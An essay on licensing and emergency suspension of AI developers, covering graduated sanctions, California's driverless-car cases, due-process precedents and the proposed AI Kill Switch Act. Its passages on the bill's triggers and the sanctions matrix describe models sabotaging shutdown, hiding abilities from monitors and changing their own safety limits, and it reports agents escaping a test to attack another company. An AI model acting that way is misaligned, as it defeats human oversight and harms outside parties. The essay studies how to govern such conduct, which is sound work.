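A company licence lets the authority act on faults that no restriction on a single model can fix. If managers falsify the test results for one model, for example, the authority has no reason to trust the results for the company's other models.

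California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues driverless car companies separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. An AI company's licence could similarly list each model and each activity that needs permission, with large training runs, internal use and release as separate entries. The authority could then suspend one entry or the whole licence. Internal use needs its own entry because a developer barred from offering a model to customers could otherwise keep using it for research, including research on its successor.

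### The enforcement pyramid and a ladder for AI

Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, set out the best-known theory of graduated sanctions in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They observe that companies obey rules for mixed reasons. A regulator that punishes every lapse antagonises firms that would have complied anyway, but some firms will exploit a regulator that only persuades. They conclude that the regulator should normally begin with persuasion, escalate if the firm refuses to cooperate, and relent when it starts to.

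They drew this as a pyramid. In their example, persuasion forms the base, followed by a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the licence and finally revocation. The layers narrow towards the top because the regulator should need the harsher sanctions less often. Those sanctions still matter, since firms listen to persuasion partly because they know that resistance can lead to them. A regulator with only one drastic sanction is weaker than it looks, because firms can guess that it won't use that sanction for an ordinary breach.

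The theory works best when the regulator and the firm deal with each other repeatedly and an early breach does little lasting harm. Frontier AI does not always meet the second condition. If thieves copy a model's weights because the developer neglected security, no later escalation will get them back. A response ladder for AI, meaning a set of sanctions ordered from mildest to most severe with rules for moving between them, should therefore let the authority start on whichever rung the danger requires. It might have seven:

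1. A warning, with a deadline for the developer to cure the breach.
2. Added licence conditions, such as outside monitoring or limits on who may use a model.
3. Throttling a model, which means limiting how fast or how widely it runs, or disabling one of its capabilities.
4. Suspension of one model.
5. Suspension of new training runs or new releases, while existing models stay in service.
6. Suspension of the company's whole licence.
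7. Revocation.

The order of the fourth and fifth rungs is debatable. Customers would much rather lose a future model than the one they use today. The developer might prefer the opposite, especially if it is about to replace the current model. An authority should compare the effects in each case. It can also combine rungs, for example by suspending one model and adding conditions to the rest.

Fines could accompany any step in the sequence of sanctions, but they should not be a step of their own, because a fine does not remove any danger and a rich developer can pay it and carry on. For every measure more severe than a warning, the authority should also state what the developer must prove to have it lifted and set a date for reviewing it.

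### The AI Kill Switch Act and the EU AI Act

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) contains a similar list in subsection (b)(2). The measures are:

- throttling or altering a system's speed, its computing power or users' access to it;
- disabling or restricting a capability;
- suspending the system;
- shutting it down;
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

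The measures would apply when there was evidence of a credible risk of a serious incident, and would have to match how severe and immediate that risk was. The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them.

The move to a backup is the most useful addition to the seven rungs above because it makes the sanctions easier to use, though it is not itself a sanction. An authority can suspend a faulty model much sooner if the hospitals that rely on it can switch to last year's version.

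Congressman Ted Lieu's office overstates the bill's requirements by saying it establishes a graduated response framework. The Secretary of Homeland Security would only have to "consider" requiring companies to be able to carry out the listed measures, though a separate provision lets the Secretary order proportionate action once an incident has occurred. All the measures concern a particular system, so none would stop the company from training or releasing another. The bill also might not cover a developer that kept its best model for internal use, because it applies only to companies that make the technology available to third parties.

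The lowest level of the graduated sanctions is in a different part of the bill. Under subsection (e), a trivial violation or technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. This is close to a warning with time to fix the problem, except that the 30 days can run without any official having noticed it.

The EU already has comparable powers in force. The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, although the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. For models that were on the market before August 2025, full enforcement begins in August 2027, according to PPC Land. This delay matters less because developers often replace their leading models.

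Under Article 93 of the *EU AI Act*, the Commission may request that a developer comply with its legal duties, reduce a risk that an evaluation has shown to be a serious concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal prevents further supply. A recall is also meant to reach customers who already have the model, which is impractical when its weights are open.

The text of Article 93 does not require the Commission to try the milder measures first. The gradual approach comes largely from enforcement policy. The European Commission says that its AI Office's first choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The office can also open a more formal dialogue before it requests a measure. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if the developer offers to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close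 the matter, much as it does in competition cases. A binding offer resembles the second rung, a licence condition, although the developer has no licence.

A developer that does not comply with these requests risks a fine under Article 101 of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore owe up to €1.2 billion. A further European Commission regulation, in force from 10 August 2026, sets out how officials must evaluate models and what safeguards apply before a fine, including access to the file and a chance to answer preliminary findings (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). The regulation's stated scope does not include proceedings that lead to a withdrawal or recall under Article 93, even though losing the European market could cost a developer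 more than the fine.

Neither law provides for barring a company from developing models. The strongest power listed in Article 93 is to have a model removed, and the strongest in the American bill is to have one shut down. Under either law, a company whose management had proved dishonest could lose several models and still be free to train another.

### When to move up or down

The response to a breach should depend on its severity, its immediacy, whether the company intended it, whether the company concealed it, whether it has happened before, and whether the company can cure it.

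Severity and immediacy matter most for the authority's immediate response. If criminals are using a model to break into hospital networks, the authority should restrict it at once, even if the developer has been honest. Intent, concealment and repetition matter more for the longer-term sanction, because they affect how far the authority can trust the developer. The choice between suspension and revocation depends on whether the developer can fix the problem, as it usually does in the older licensed fields.

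The U.S. House of Representatives bill makes a similar division, with graduated measures that depend on the severity and immediacy of the risk. When officials set the size of a fine, they must also consider culpability, earlier violations, good-faith efforts to comply and whether the company disclosed the breach voluntarily. The division protects an honest developer with a dangerous model, which may need to stop immediately but does not deserve punishment. It also keeps an authority from responding to every lie with emergency measures.

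Concealment should weigh heavily in the choice of sanction because the lighter sanctions depend on information from the developer. A warning is useful only if the authority can trust the company's report that it has fixed the fault. The authority must distinguish concealment by the company from concealment by the model. Under the bill, a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system is a serious incident. That could justify suspending the model immediately, but a company that discovers and reports the behaviour has done what the authority wants, and should not face a heavier initial sanction for it.

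Repetition counts most when the same fault returns after the developer said it had fixed it. Five unrelated late reports in three years may only mean that the company needs more compliance staff, but the same security failure twice in a year suggests that the repair did not work or was never made.

The following matrix applies these criteria to some likely breaches.

| Breach | Usual first response | Reasons to go higher | Reasons to go lower |
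|---|---|---|---|
| Late or incomplete safety report | Warning with 30 days to cure | Repeated lateness, or omission of a known danger | None needed if the developer cures it in time |
| Weak security around the weights | Conditions with a short deadline, and no larger training runs until the developer meets it | An intruder has gained access, or the deadline passes | An outside test confirms the repair |
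| Release without a required evaluation | Suspension of further releases until the developer completes the evaluation | Evidence that managers skipped it to launch sooner | The model passes, and the omission was a mistake |
| Model gives effective help with cyberattacks | Disabling that capability, or limiting it to vetted customers | The restriction fails, or attacks are already under way | Tests show that the help adds little to what attackers already have |
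| Model evades monitoring or a shutdown command | Immediate suspension of the model | The same behaviour appears in the developer's other models | The developer finds the cause and independent tests confirm the repair |
| Managers knowingly submit false test results | Suspension of the affected model and of new releases | The deception involved senior management or several models | The company reports it and removes those responsible |
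| Company defies a suspension order | Suspension of the company's licence, then revocation if defiance continues | Continued operation puts people in immediate danger | The company had a reasonable doubt about what the order covered |

A published matrix would make sanctions more predictable and make it harder for officials to single out a company they dislike. It could also help a developer plan a profitable breach that draws only a light sanction, much as some British drivers ask for a short ban to avoid a retest. The authority should be able to depart from the matrix if it gives written reasons, which a court or tribunal could review.

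### Driverless cars in California

California offers a useful test of graduated sanctions because its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies whose software drives cars. Until 2026, the DMV's only sanctions were suspending or revoking a permit, and it used them sparingly, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

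In August 2023 another state agency allowed Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), to expand its commercial service. Within days its cars were blocking emergency crews and freezing at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet instead of suspending the company, in effect creating an intermediate sanction that the rules did not provide for.

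On 2 October 2023 another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked to a stop, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath it, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph. According to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023), Cruise met officials the next day and showed them footage that ended at the first stop. The department learned of the later movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise told reporters that it had shown officials the full video from the start (Los Angeles Times, 2023), but the DMV stood by its account.

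The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, but let it keep its permit to test with a safety driver. Its grounds included that the cars were dangerous and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The accident happened under the deployment permit, but the DMV also suspended driverless testing because the same software might make the same mistake there, whereas a safety driver could intervene. Having separate permits let the DMV stop the activity it considered dangerous while leaving Cruise a way to test a repair.

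The suspension had "no set time", according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), though the department told Cruise what it had to do to get the permits back. Cruise never regained its permission to drive without a human in California. It grounded its fleet nationwide for a time, its founder resigned, and it dismissed nine executives and a quarter of its workforce. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business (Mathews 2024). The California State Assembly paper calls the DMV's action a revocation in one passage and a suspension in another. The order was a suspension, but the confusion is understandable because the suspension outlasted the business.

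The suspension was only one cause of Cruise's end. GM also decided that developing a robotaxi business would cost more than it wanted to spend, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. Still, the case shows that a company can fail before it fixes the fault, particularly if its parent is already worried about money. An AI developer with large debts for data centres could be in the same position after a few months without income.

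Tesla's case was slower and concerned advertising. From May 2021 the company marketed driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", though drivers had to supervise them. The DMV brought proceedings against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences in November 2023. An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and in November proposed suspending both licences for 30 days.

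In December 2025 the department accepted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturer's licence and said it would suspend the dealer licence for 30 days only if Tesla failed to deal with the term "Autopilot" within 60 days. Tesla had already changed the other name to say that drivers must supervise the system. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and would keep both licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

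A specific demand with a deadline and a believable sanction got Tesla to comply in about two months, after four and a half years without success. Tesla only had to change some words, however, and a developer ordered to rebuild its security might have resisted longer. The 25 months between the DMV's accusation and its decision are a worse sign for AI, because a developer could train, sell and retire several models in that time.

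The California DMV added intermediate sanctions in April 2026. It had explained a year earlier that it needed them because its existing powers allowed only a complete stop (California DMV, 2025). The new rules let it limit a company's fleet size, location, speed and operation in certain weather (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). It can also require a human in the car. A company can ask the department to lift a restriction by submitting data that show how it has addressed the fault, and the department must lift it once satisfied.

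The California DMV's adopted text also distinguishes among breaches. The department must normally give 30 days' notice before it suspends or revokes a deployment permit, including for incorrect information in an application. It can act immediately if a company misrepresents the safety of its driving system or if its cars pose an imminent hazard. An immediate suspension based on a federal recall applies only to the recalled vehicles.

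Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was an early test of the new rules. Its cars drove into active construction zones in May 2026, and restrictions and corrective measures followed. In November three of its cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around a police operation to slow traffic. Starting 11 November, the DMV barred the company from freeways until it shows that it has corrected the problem, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported.

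California's freeway order covers both deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). It does not affect Waymo's service on city streets. Waymo told Paoletto that the incidents near the Highway 101 site involved no collisions or injuries (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, which the order did not require (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

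The DMV treated Waymo more leniently than Cruise, and the criteria above support the difference. Waymo's fault had recurred after attempts to correct it, which justified a more severe sanction than before. But the fault concerned one type of road, and the DMV did not accuse the company of hiding anything. Cruise's alleged concealment would still permit immediate suspension under the 2026 rules. The comparison is imperfect because the DMV could not have imposed a freeway ban on Cruise in 2023. Waymo also had not shown by early December that the ban would produce a lasting repair.

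An AI model's dangerous abilities are also harder to separate from its useful ones than freeways are from other roads. A model that can find security flaws for an attacker can also find them for an engineer who wants to repair them, so disabling the ability removes something many customers pay for. An authority would more often have to restrict who uses an ability than remove it.

### Companies that seem too important to punish

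Critics may object that no authority would ever revoke the licence of a company that the economy or the military depends on. If banks, hospitals and the armed forces all ran on one developer's models, revocation would hurt them immediately, while the harm it prevented might be uncertain. The company would know this and could treat the threat of revocation as a bluff. Milder sanctions would also be less effective, since a developer has less reason to accept a condition if it expects refusal to have little consequence.

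There is some evidence that regulators are reluctant to sanction large companies. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would have the Secretary consider whether graduated measures could disrupt critical infrastructure, which is sensible but gives officials a reason to hold back from sanctioning the largest developers. California's DMV preferred a voluntary agreement to suspending Cruise in August 2023, and it permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturer's licence. Its announcement of the Tesla decision did not mention protecting jobs or production, so that case is only weak evidence.

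The authority could make developers less indispensable by requiring critical users to keep a tested backup from another developer, though this would cost the users money and the backup might be a worse model. Temporarily exempting hospitals or the military from a suspension would also make it easier to suspend a developer, but it would reward developers for tying themselves to customers that the government wants to protect.

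Suspending new releases is more promising. Nobody depends on an unreleased model, so an authority can hold it back without interrupting any service, and the developer will lose ground to competitors every week. The same is true of new training runs. This would fail if the government badly wanted the next model, for example because officials feared that a rival country would soon have a better one. The authority would then need enough independence to displease the government, which a ladder of sanctions cannot provide.

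Officials' reluctance also affects deterrence, as a simple calculation shows. A developer that weighs a breach purely as a business decision will compare the gain with the expected cost:

expected cost = chance of detection × chance that the authority imposes the sanction × cost of the sanction

Suppose skipping a required evaluation lets a developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $300 million. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

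| Sanction | Chance of detection | Chance of imposition after detection | Cost to the developer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | 50% | 0.5% | $50 billion | $125 million |
| Suspension of the model for 30 days | 50% | 60% | $2 billion | $600 million |

Revocation would cost the developer 25 times as much as the suspension, but the developer reasonably expects that the authority will almost never revoke a licence. As a result, only the suspension makes the breach unprofitable.

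The result depends heavily on that expectation. The two sanctions would deter equally if the chance of revocation rose from 0.5% to 2.4%, and no company can estimate such chances so precisely. The calculation therefore doesn't justify abolishing revocation. Keeping both sanctions would produce an expected cost of $725 million, more than either alone. Milder sanctions may also improve detection, because employees might hesitate to report a breach if the report could close the company and put them out of work.

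Even a mild sanction has to cost the developer more than it gains from the breach. Cruise later faced a fine of $112,500 for withholding the video, calculated at $7,500 a day, according to The Drive's *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back*. GM said in June 2024 that it was giving Cruise $850 million in cash, so the fine can hardly have affected Cruise's decisions. The AI Kill Switch Act's ordinary maximum of $2 million a day would also be too low in the example above. A developer in breach for 30 days would owe at most $60 million and keep $240 million of its gain, even if it were certain to be caught and punished.

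Deterrence also works only on breaches that a company chooses to commit. A developer that believes its security is adequate will not weigh a suspension against the gain from poor security, and a larger penalty may not make it recheck its security. The authority would have to find such faults by inspection.

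## Suspending a licence before a hearing

Some faults are too dangerous to leave alone while a tribunal considers them. If an inspector finds an intruder copying a model's weights, the licensing authority will want to suspend the developer's licence immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. American law often allows this, even though courts treat a licence as property once an authority has granted it, and the Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process, meaning notice, a hearing and an impartial decision. The Supreme Court has worked out when the hearing can come after the suspension in cases about a benefit claimant, several drivers, a horse trainer and a banker.

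### The three factors

The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire about his health and obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. It then told him it thought he had recovered, gave its reasons and invited him to send more evidence. He disagreed in writing, and the government decided to stop the payments. He sued, arguing that the government owed him a hearing first, as the Court had required for welfare payments in 1970.

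The Court ruled against him. It held that judges should work out what procedure is due by weighing three factors:

1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of those safeguards.

Eldridge could still have had a full hearing later, with back payments if he won. A suspended AI developer has a stronger claim on the first factor, because it probably won't recover its lost revenue or the customers who left. The second factor depends on how good the government's evidence is, and the third mainly on what the model might do in the weeks before a hearing ends. Harm to the developer's customers doesn't clearly fall under any of the three, although a court could count it as part of the public interest.

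### The licence cases

*Bell v. Burson* (1971) predates the three-factor test but is still a useful precedent for licence holders. A Georgia clergyman drove between three rural communities for his ministry. A five-year-old girl rode her bicycle into the side of his car, and her parents claimed $5,000. Georgia suspended the licence of any uninsured driver involved in an accident unless the driver put up security for the claim, and the official at his hearing refused to consider whether he was at fault. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the state did not need to hold a full trial, but had to decide before suspending his licence whether there was a reasonable possibility of a judgment against him. The Court would have allowed the state to suspend first in an emergency, but this was not one, since the law existed only to make sure that accident victims could collect compensation.

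A court can also protect the driver by putting the suspension on hold. In *Jennings v. Mahoney* (1971), which concerned a Utah motorist under a similar law, the U.S. Supreme Court saw a substantial question about whether the law's procedure satisfied *Bell*. But a state court had already stayed the suspension and held a hearing, so this motorist had no grounds for complaint.

Road safety was decisive in *Dixon v. Love* (1977), in which the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Illinois to revoke a truck driver's licence without first holding a hearing. Love's licence had been suspended twice before he received three speeding convictions within a year. Illinois rules required the state to revoke the licence of anyone who earned a third suspension in ten years. Love had been able to contest each speeding charge in court, so a further hearing would only have let him plead for leniency. He could also apply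 for a restricted permit to drive for work. If he requested a full hearing in writing, the state had 20 days to schedule one for the earliest practical date, and the Court accepted that timetable.

The ruling in *Dixon v. Love* concerned a revocation based only on a count of the driver's suspensions. Justice Stevens pointed out in a separate opinion that the Court had not approved revocation on an official's one-sided judgment that a driver's record showed "disrespect for the traffic laws".

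In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a Massachusetts law that suspended a driver's licence for 90 days, before any hearing, on the basis of a single police report that the driver had refused a breath test. Police in Acton had arrested Donald Montrym after a collision in May 1976. He refused the test, spoke to a lawyer, and asked for the test about twenty minutes later, but the police would no longer give it. A court dismissed the drink-driving charge, but the state still suspended his licence for the refusal. The risk of error seemed small because the officer had sworn to the report under penalty of perjury and a second officer had witnessed the refusal. A driver could also get a hearing on the day of the suspension by going to a local office. The state said a decision took one or two days, while Montrym said it took no more than ten.

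Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the state was punishing a driver for not cooperating rather than removing a dangerous one from the road, and that nobody can undo a suspension already served. His first objection is a good reason for an AI authority to use emergency suspension only in cases of danger. A developer that refuses to hand over documents may be hiding something serious, but the authority should have to say what it suspects.

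*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) is the most useful case on timing. A urine test found a drug in a horse that had finished second in a New York harness race. The horse's trainer, John Barchi, said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him. Racing officials suspended him for 15 days under a rule that presumed the trainer was at fault. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that they could act before a hearing, because the test result and the presumption gave them probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for believing he had broken the rules. At that stage, the officials could rely on an expert's statement that nobody had yet challenged.

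Barchi still won, because the law set no date for a hearing and gave the racing board another 30 days after the hearing to decide. A trainer was as likely as not to serve the whole suspension before the state had to prove anything. The Court required a hearing that would begin and end "without appreciable delay".

Nine years later, in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a much longer wait. A grand jury had charged the president of a small Iowa bank with making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC suspended him without a hearing. By statute it had to hold one within 30 days of his request and decide within another 60. The Court unanimously upheld this 90-day limit. It said that the acceptable length of a delay depends on the harm to the suspended person, the government's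 reason for the delay, and the chance that the first decision was wrong. The chance of error was small because the grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause. The Court added that a suspended banker has an interest in a careful decision, since a hurried official who is unsure will probably leave the suspension in place.

These rulings do not firmly distinguish suspension from revocation. Illinois, for example, revoked Love's licence first and offered the hearing later. The distinction is clearer for public employees. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court let a state suspend a tenured employee without pay before any hearing, whereas an earlier case required at least a limited hearing before dismissal. Congress should bar the authority from revoking an AI developer's licence before a hearing. A suspension removes the danger just as quickly, so revoking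 the licence first would add no safety.

### What the cases would permit for AI

In each case where the U.S. Supreme Court let the state act before a hearing, someone had already established the main fact fairly reliably. Courts had convicted Love, two officers had seen Montrym refuse a breath test, a laboratory had tested the horse, and a grand jury had indicted the banker. The quality of this initial evidence matters less when the hearing comes before the suspension. In *Illinois v. Batchelder* (1983), the Court did not require an arresting officer to set out detailed evidence in an affidavit, because the driver could have a hearing before losing the licence.

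Some facts about AI developers are almost as easy to establish, such as whether a developer released a model without a required evaluation, or whether the model failed a test that the rules named in advance. Qualified people will disagree about whether a new ability makes the model too dangerous to leave in service, because that is much more a matter of opinion. After *Barchi*, a signed statement from a government testing laboratory would probably be enough for a short suspension. A statute could make such suspensions safer by listing objective triggers, as Illinois did with its points. A list would miss dangers that nobody foresaw, so the authority would also need a general emergency power, preferably with an earlier hearing for any developer it suspends under that power.

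A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the timing of a hearing after suspension affects whether the authority can skip the one before it. Suppose that officials who want to suspend a model are mistaken 20% of the time, that a ten-day hearing beforehand would catch three-quarters of their mistakes, and that a suspension costs the developer $40 million a day.

expected saving from a prior hearing = 15% × $40 million × days until a later hearing would correct the mistake

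expected cost of waiting = 80% × 10 days × daily harm from a dangerous model

If a later hearing would correct a mistake within 10 days, a prior hearing saves $60 million on average, and skipping it makes sense once a dangerous model would do more than $7.5 million of harm a day. If the correction takes 90 days, the saving rises to $540 million, and the harm would have to exceed $67.5 million a day. An authority that is slow to correct mistakes therefore needs a much greater danger to justify suspending a licence before a hearing. Judges do not calculate like this, and nobody could estimate the daily harm so precisely, but the result is consistent with the emphasis on prompt hearings in *Mackey* and *Barchi*.

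The authority can also reduce mistakes without holding a hearing. Sixteen days passed between Barchi's notice and his suspension, and investigators heard his side more than once. An AI authority may have only an afternoon to decide, but it could still send the developer its evidence and allow three hours for a reply. That would catch the simplest errors, such as a test run on the wrong version of the model.

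### Section 558(c) and its exceptions

The Constitution sets the minimum procedure, and section 558(c) of Title 5 adds the right to written notice and a chance to comply before proceedings begin. None of these Supreme Court cases guarantees a chance to comply. A developer with weak security could use that chance to fix its security and avoid proceedings.

The agency can skip both steps if the breach was wilful, or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". Federal appeals courts disagree about what counts as wilful. Some include careless disregard of a known rule, while others require something closer to deliberate wrongdoing. Under the broader definition, a developer that ignored a warning about its security could lose its chance to fix the problem even if it never meant to break the law.

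The exception for public health, interest or safety could be very wide for AI. Congress would license frontier developers because their models might be dangerous, so an official could connect almost any breach with public safety. A missing report might leave a dangerous ability undisclosed, and weak security might let a hostile state steal the weights. "Public interest" is broader still, since it could include economic or diplomatic aims unrelated to any accident or attack.

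The better reading of "requires" is that the agency must explain why safety cannot wait for the developer to receive notice and fix the breach, which is harder than showing that the breach relates to safety. An intruder inside the developer's network would pass that test, because the weights could be stolen before the developer replied, but a late report rarely would. A court might still defer to officials who cited secret intelligence, so an AI statute should settle the point. It could limit the exception to serious harm likely to occur before a cure period ends, and require the authority to give its reasons in writing.

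An agency that validly uses the exception may skip only the notice and the chance to come into compliance. Its own statute must still authorise the suspension, and the Constitution still entitles the developer to a prompt hearing.

### Evidence that speed matters

The best evidence on early suspension comes from comparing drink-driving suspensions imposed soon after the breath test with those imposed after a conviction. In 2007, Alexander Wagenaar and Mildred Maldonado-Molina, epidemiologists at the University of Florida, compared the two policies using 26 years of federal crash data from 46 states, according to Scientific American. They estimated the effect of each state's laws separately, allowing for other trends and other measures against drink-driving, then pooled the results.

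Suspending drivers' licences before conviction reduced alcohol-related involvement in fatal crashes by 5%, saving an estimated 800 or more lives a year. The effect was similar for light and heavy drinkers. Wagenaar told a magazine that mandatory suspension after conviction had "virtually no effect".

Speed may not explain all of the difference. An agency that suspends drivers administratively needs less proof than a criminal court, so it probably catches more of them, and drivers may respond to the greater certainty of losing their licence as much as to the shorter wait. Some crash records also lacked alcohol readings, so the researchers had to estimate them. The study measures the benefit of suspending licences first, but crash data cannot show how many innocent drivers lost theirs.

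Findings in an older review, *Prevention of Drinking and Driving*, also support the view that the laws work mainly by deterring drivers who still have a licence. The review reports that more than half of suspended drivers keep driving, though less often and more cautiously, and that suspensions of less than three months seem not to reduce repeat offences.

For hosted AI models, by contrast, suspension probably prevents harm more by stopping use than by deterring developers. An order to switch off the servers stops almost all use of the model, so a short suspension can prevent harm even if it deters nobody. Deterrence is harder to predict because there are only a few frontier developers and, unlike most drunk drivers, they will have lawyers planning for a suspension. The study supports giving an authority the power to act early, but it can't show how often that power would be worth using against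 an AI company.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm, which two language models had coded under rules fixed in advance. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where somebody could have stopped it but didn't, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and social harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. An emergency power would therefore help most in the first group, and for agents it would have to come with a duty to build systems that somebody can stop. The coding required a good deal of judgment about what might have happened, so the proportions are only a guide.

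### The AI Kill Switch Act's emergency order

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is the most detailed American proposal for an emergency stop. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked another AI company, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. Subsection (c) of the House text would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to limit or shut down a model. The Secretary would act through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

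The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The definition includes four kinds of event:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
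- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing.

Requiring an incident to have already happened is a serious weakness. If evaluators discovered that a model was about to help someone attack a power grid, the Secretary would have to wait unless the model had also hidden something or escaped control. Commerce's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models followed a demonstration that users could get round a safeguard, which probably would not have met this requirement either. By contrast, the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act covers imminent catastrophic risks.

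The trigger is also too easy to meet because it requires no minimum level of harm. A model that conceals one trivial action from a monitor has caused a covered incident. The Secretary's response must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so a trivial concealment should not lead to a shutdown. But a company resisting a shutdown would have to rely on the general word "proportionate".

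Even the attack that preceded the bill is a doubtful case. As Perez describes it, about 700 OpenAI agents left an internal test in July 2026 and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company could argue that this happened during structured testing. The government could reply that the test legally ended when the agents reached the open internet, because the bill defines red-teaming (a form of adversarial testing) as work in a controlled environment. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. During those four days, the Secretary might not have known which company to order to stop.

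Once the Secretary issues an order, the company must carry it out as soon as practicable. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary has not answered after five days, the request fails automatically. The company may also petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, within 60 days of the order.

The numbers resemble the Federal Aviation Administration's emergency procedure, but they do different work.

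| | FAA emergency order | AI Kill Switch Act order |
|---|---|---|
| Who first reviews it | The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency | The Secretary who issued it |
| Time to ask for that review | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Time to answer | Five days | Five days, after which silence counts as refusal |
| Hearing on the facts | Before an administrative law judge | None in the bill |
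| What the 60-day limit controls | The Board must decide the appeal | The company must file its court petition |

An airline can therefore expect an independent decision on the facts within about two months, whereas an AI company would have 60 days to go to court and the court would have no deadline to rule.

A judge would probably accept a decision to stop a dangerous model before holding a hearing. Public safety justified immediate action in *Dixon* and *Mackey*, and a model that had sabotaged its own shutdown would be at least as urgent a case as a driver who refused a breath test. The procedure after the suspension is much weaker. In *Barchi* the Supreme Court called for a prompt hearing that would definitely settle the dispute. An official's silence would not settle it, and would leave the appeals court without reasons to review. Appeals courts normally rely on the agency's record and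 do not hear witnesses, so a company that disputed a technical finding might never be able to question the person who made it.

The government could cite *Mallen*, where the Supreme Court held that due process does not always require oral testimony. The Court also refused to strike down a law merely because officials might apply it unfairly in other cases. Those points could save the bill as a whole, since the Secretary might choose to offer a proper hearing. But the banker in *Mallen* had a right to argue in person and to receive a reasoned decision within 90 days. A company that spent four months under an order with no hearing would have a strong case against that order.

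The bill does provide a hearing before the Secretary imposes a fine, and the fine for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day. So, presumably against the sponsors' wishes, a company would get a hearing if it disobeyed the order but would have no right to one if it obeyed, even if the shutdown cost it far more than the fine.

Two other omissions make the problem worse. The order has no expiry date, so it lasts until the Secretary lifts it or a court sets it aside. Montrym's suspension would have ended after 90 days and Barchi's after 15, even if they had lost every argument. The bill also does not state how sure the Secretary must be that an incident occurred. A court would probably apply the general rule that agency decisions must not be arbitrary, but that is a standard for reviewing orders and gives little guidance to an official who must quickly decide whether to issue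 one.

Few laws elsewhere offer a better example. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding duties about stopping a system in only seven. None fully specified when a system may start again.

### Threshold, duration, expiry and signature

A licensing statute could require probable cause for suspension before a hearing, and apply that standard to future harm as well as past incidents. The authority would need reasonable grounds to believe that the model will cause serious harm before a hearing could finish, and that no milder measure would prevent it. A higher standard, such as the clear and convincing evidence used to discipline lawyers, would protect developers better but would often be impossible to meet in the first few hours. The developer could insist on stronger proof at the hearing, once both sides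 have had time to run tests.

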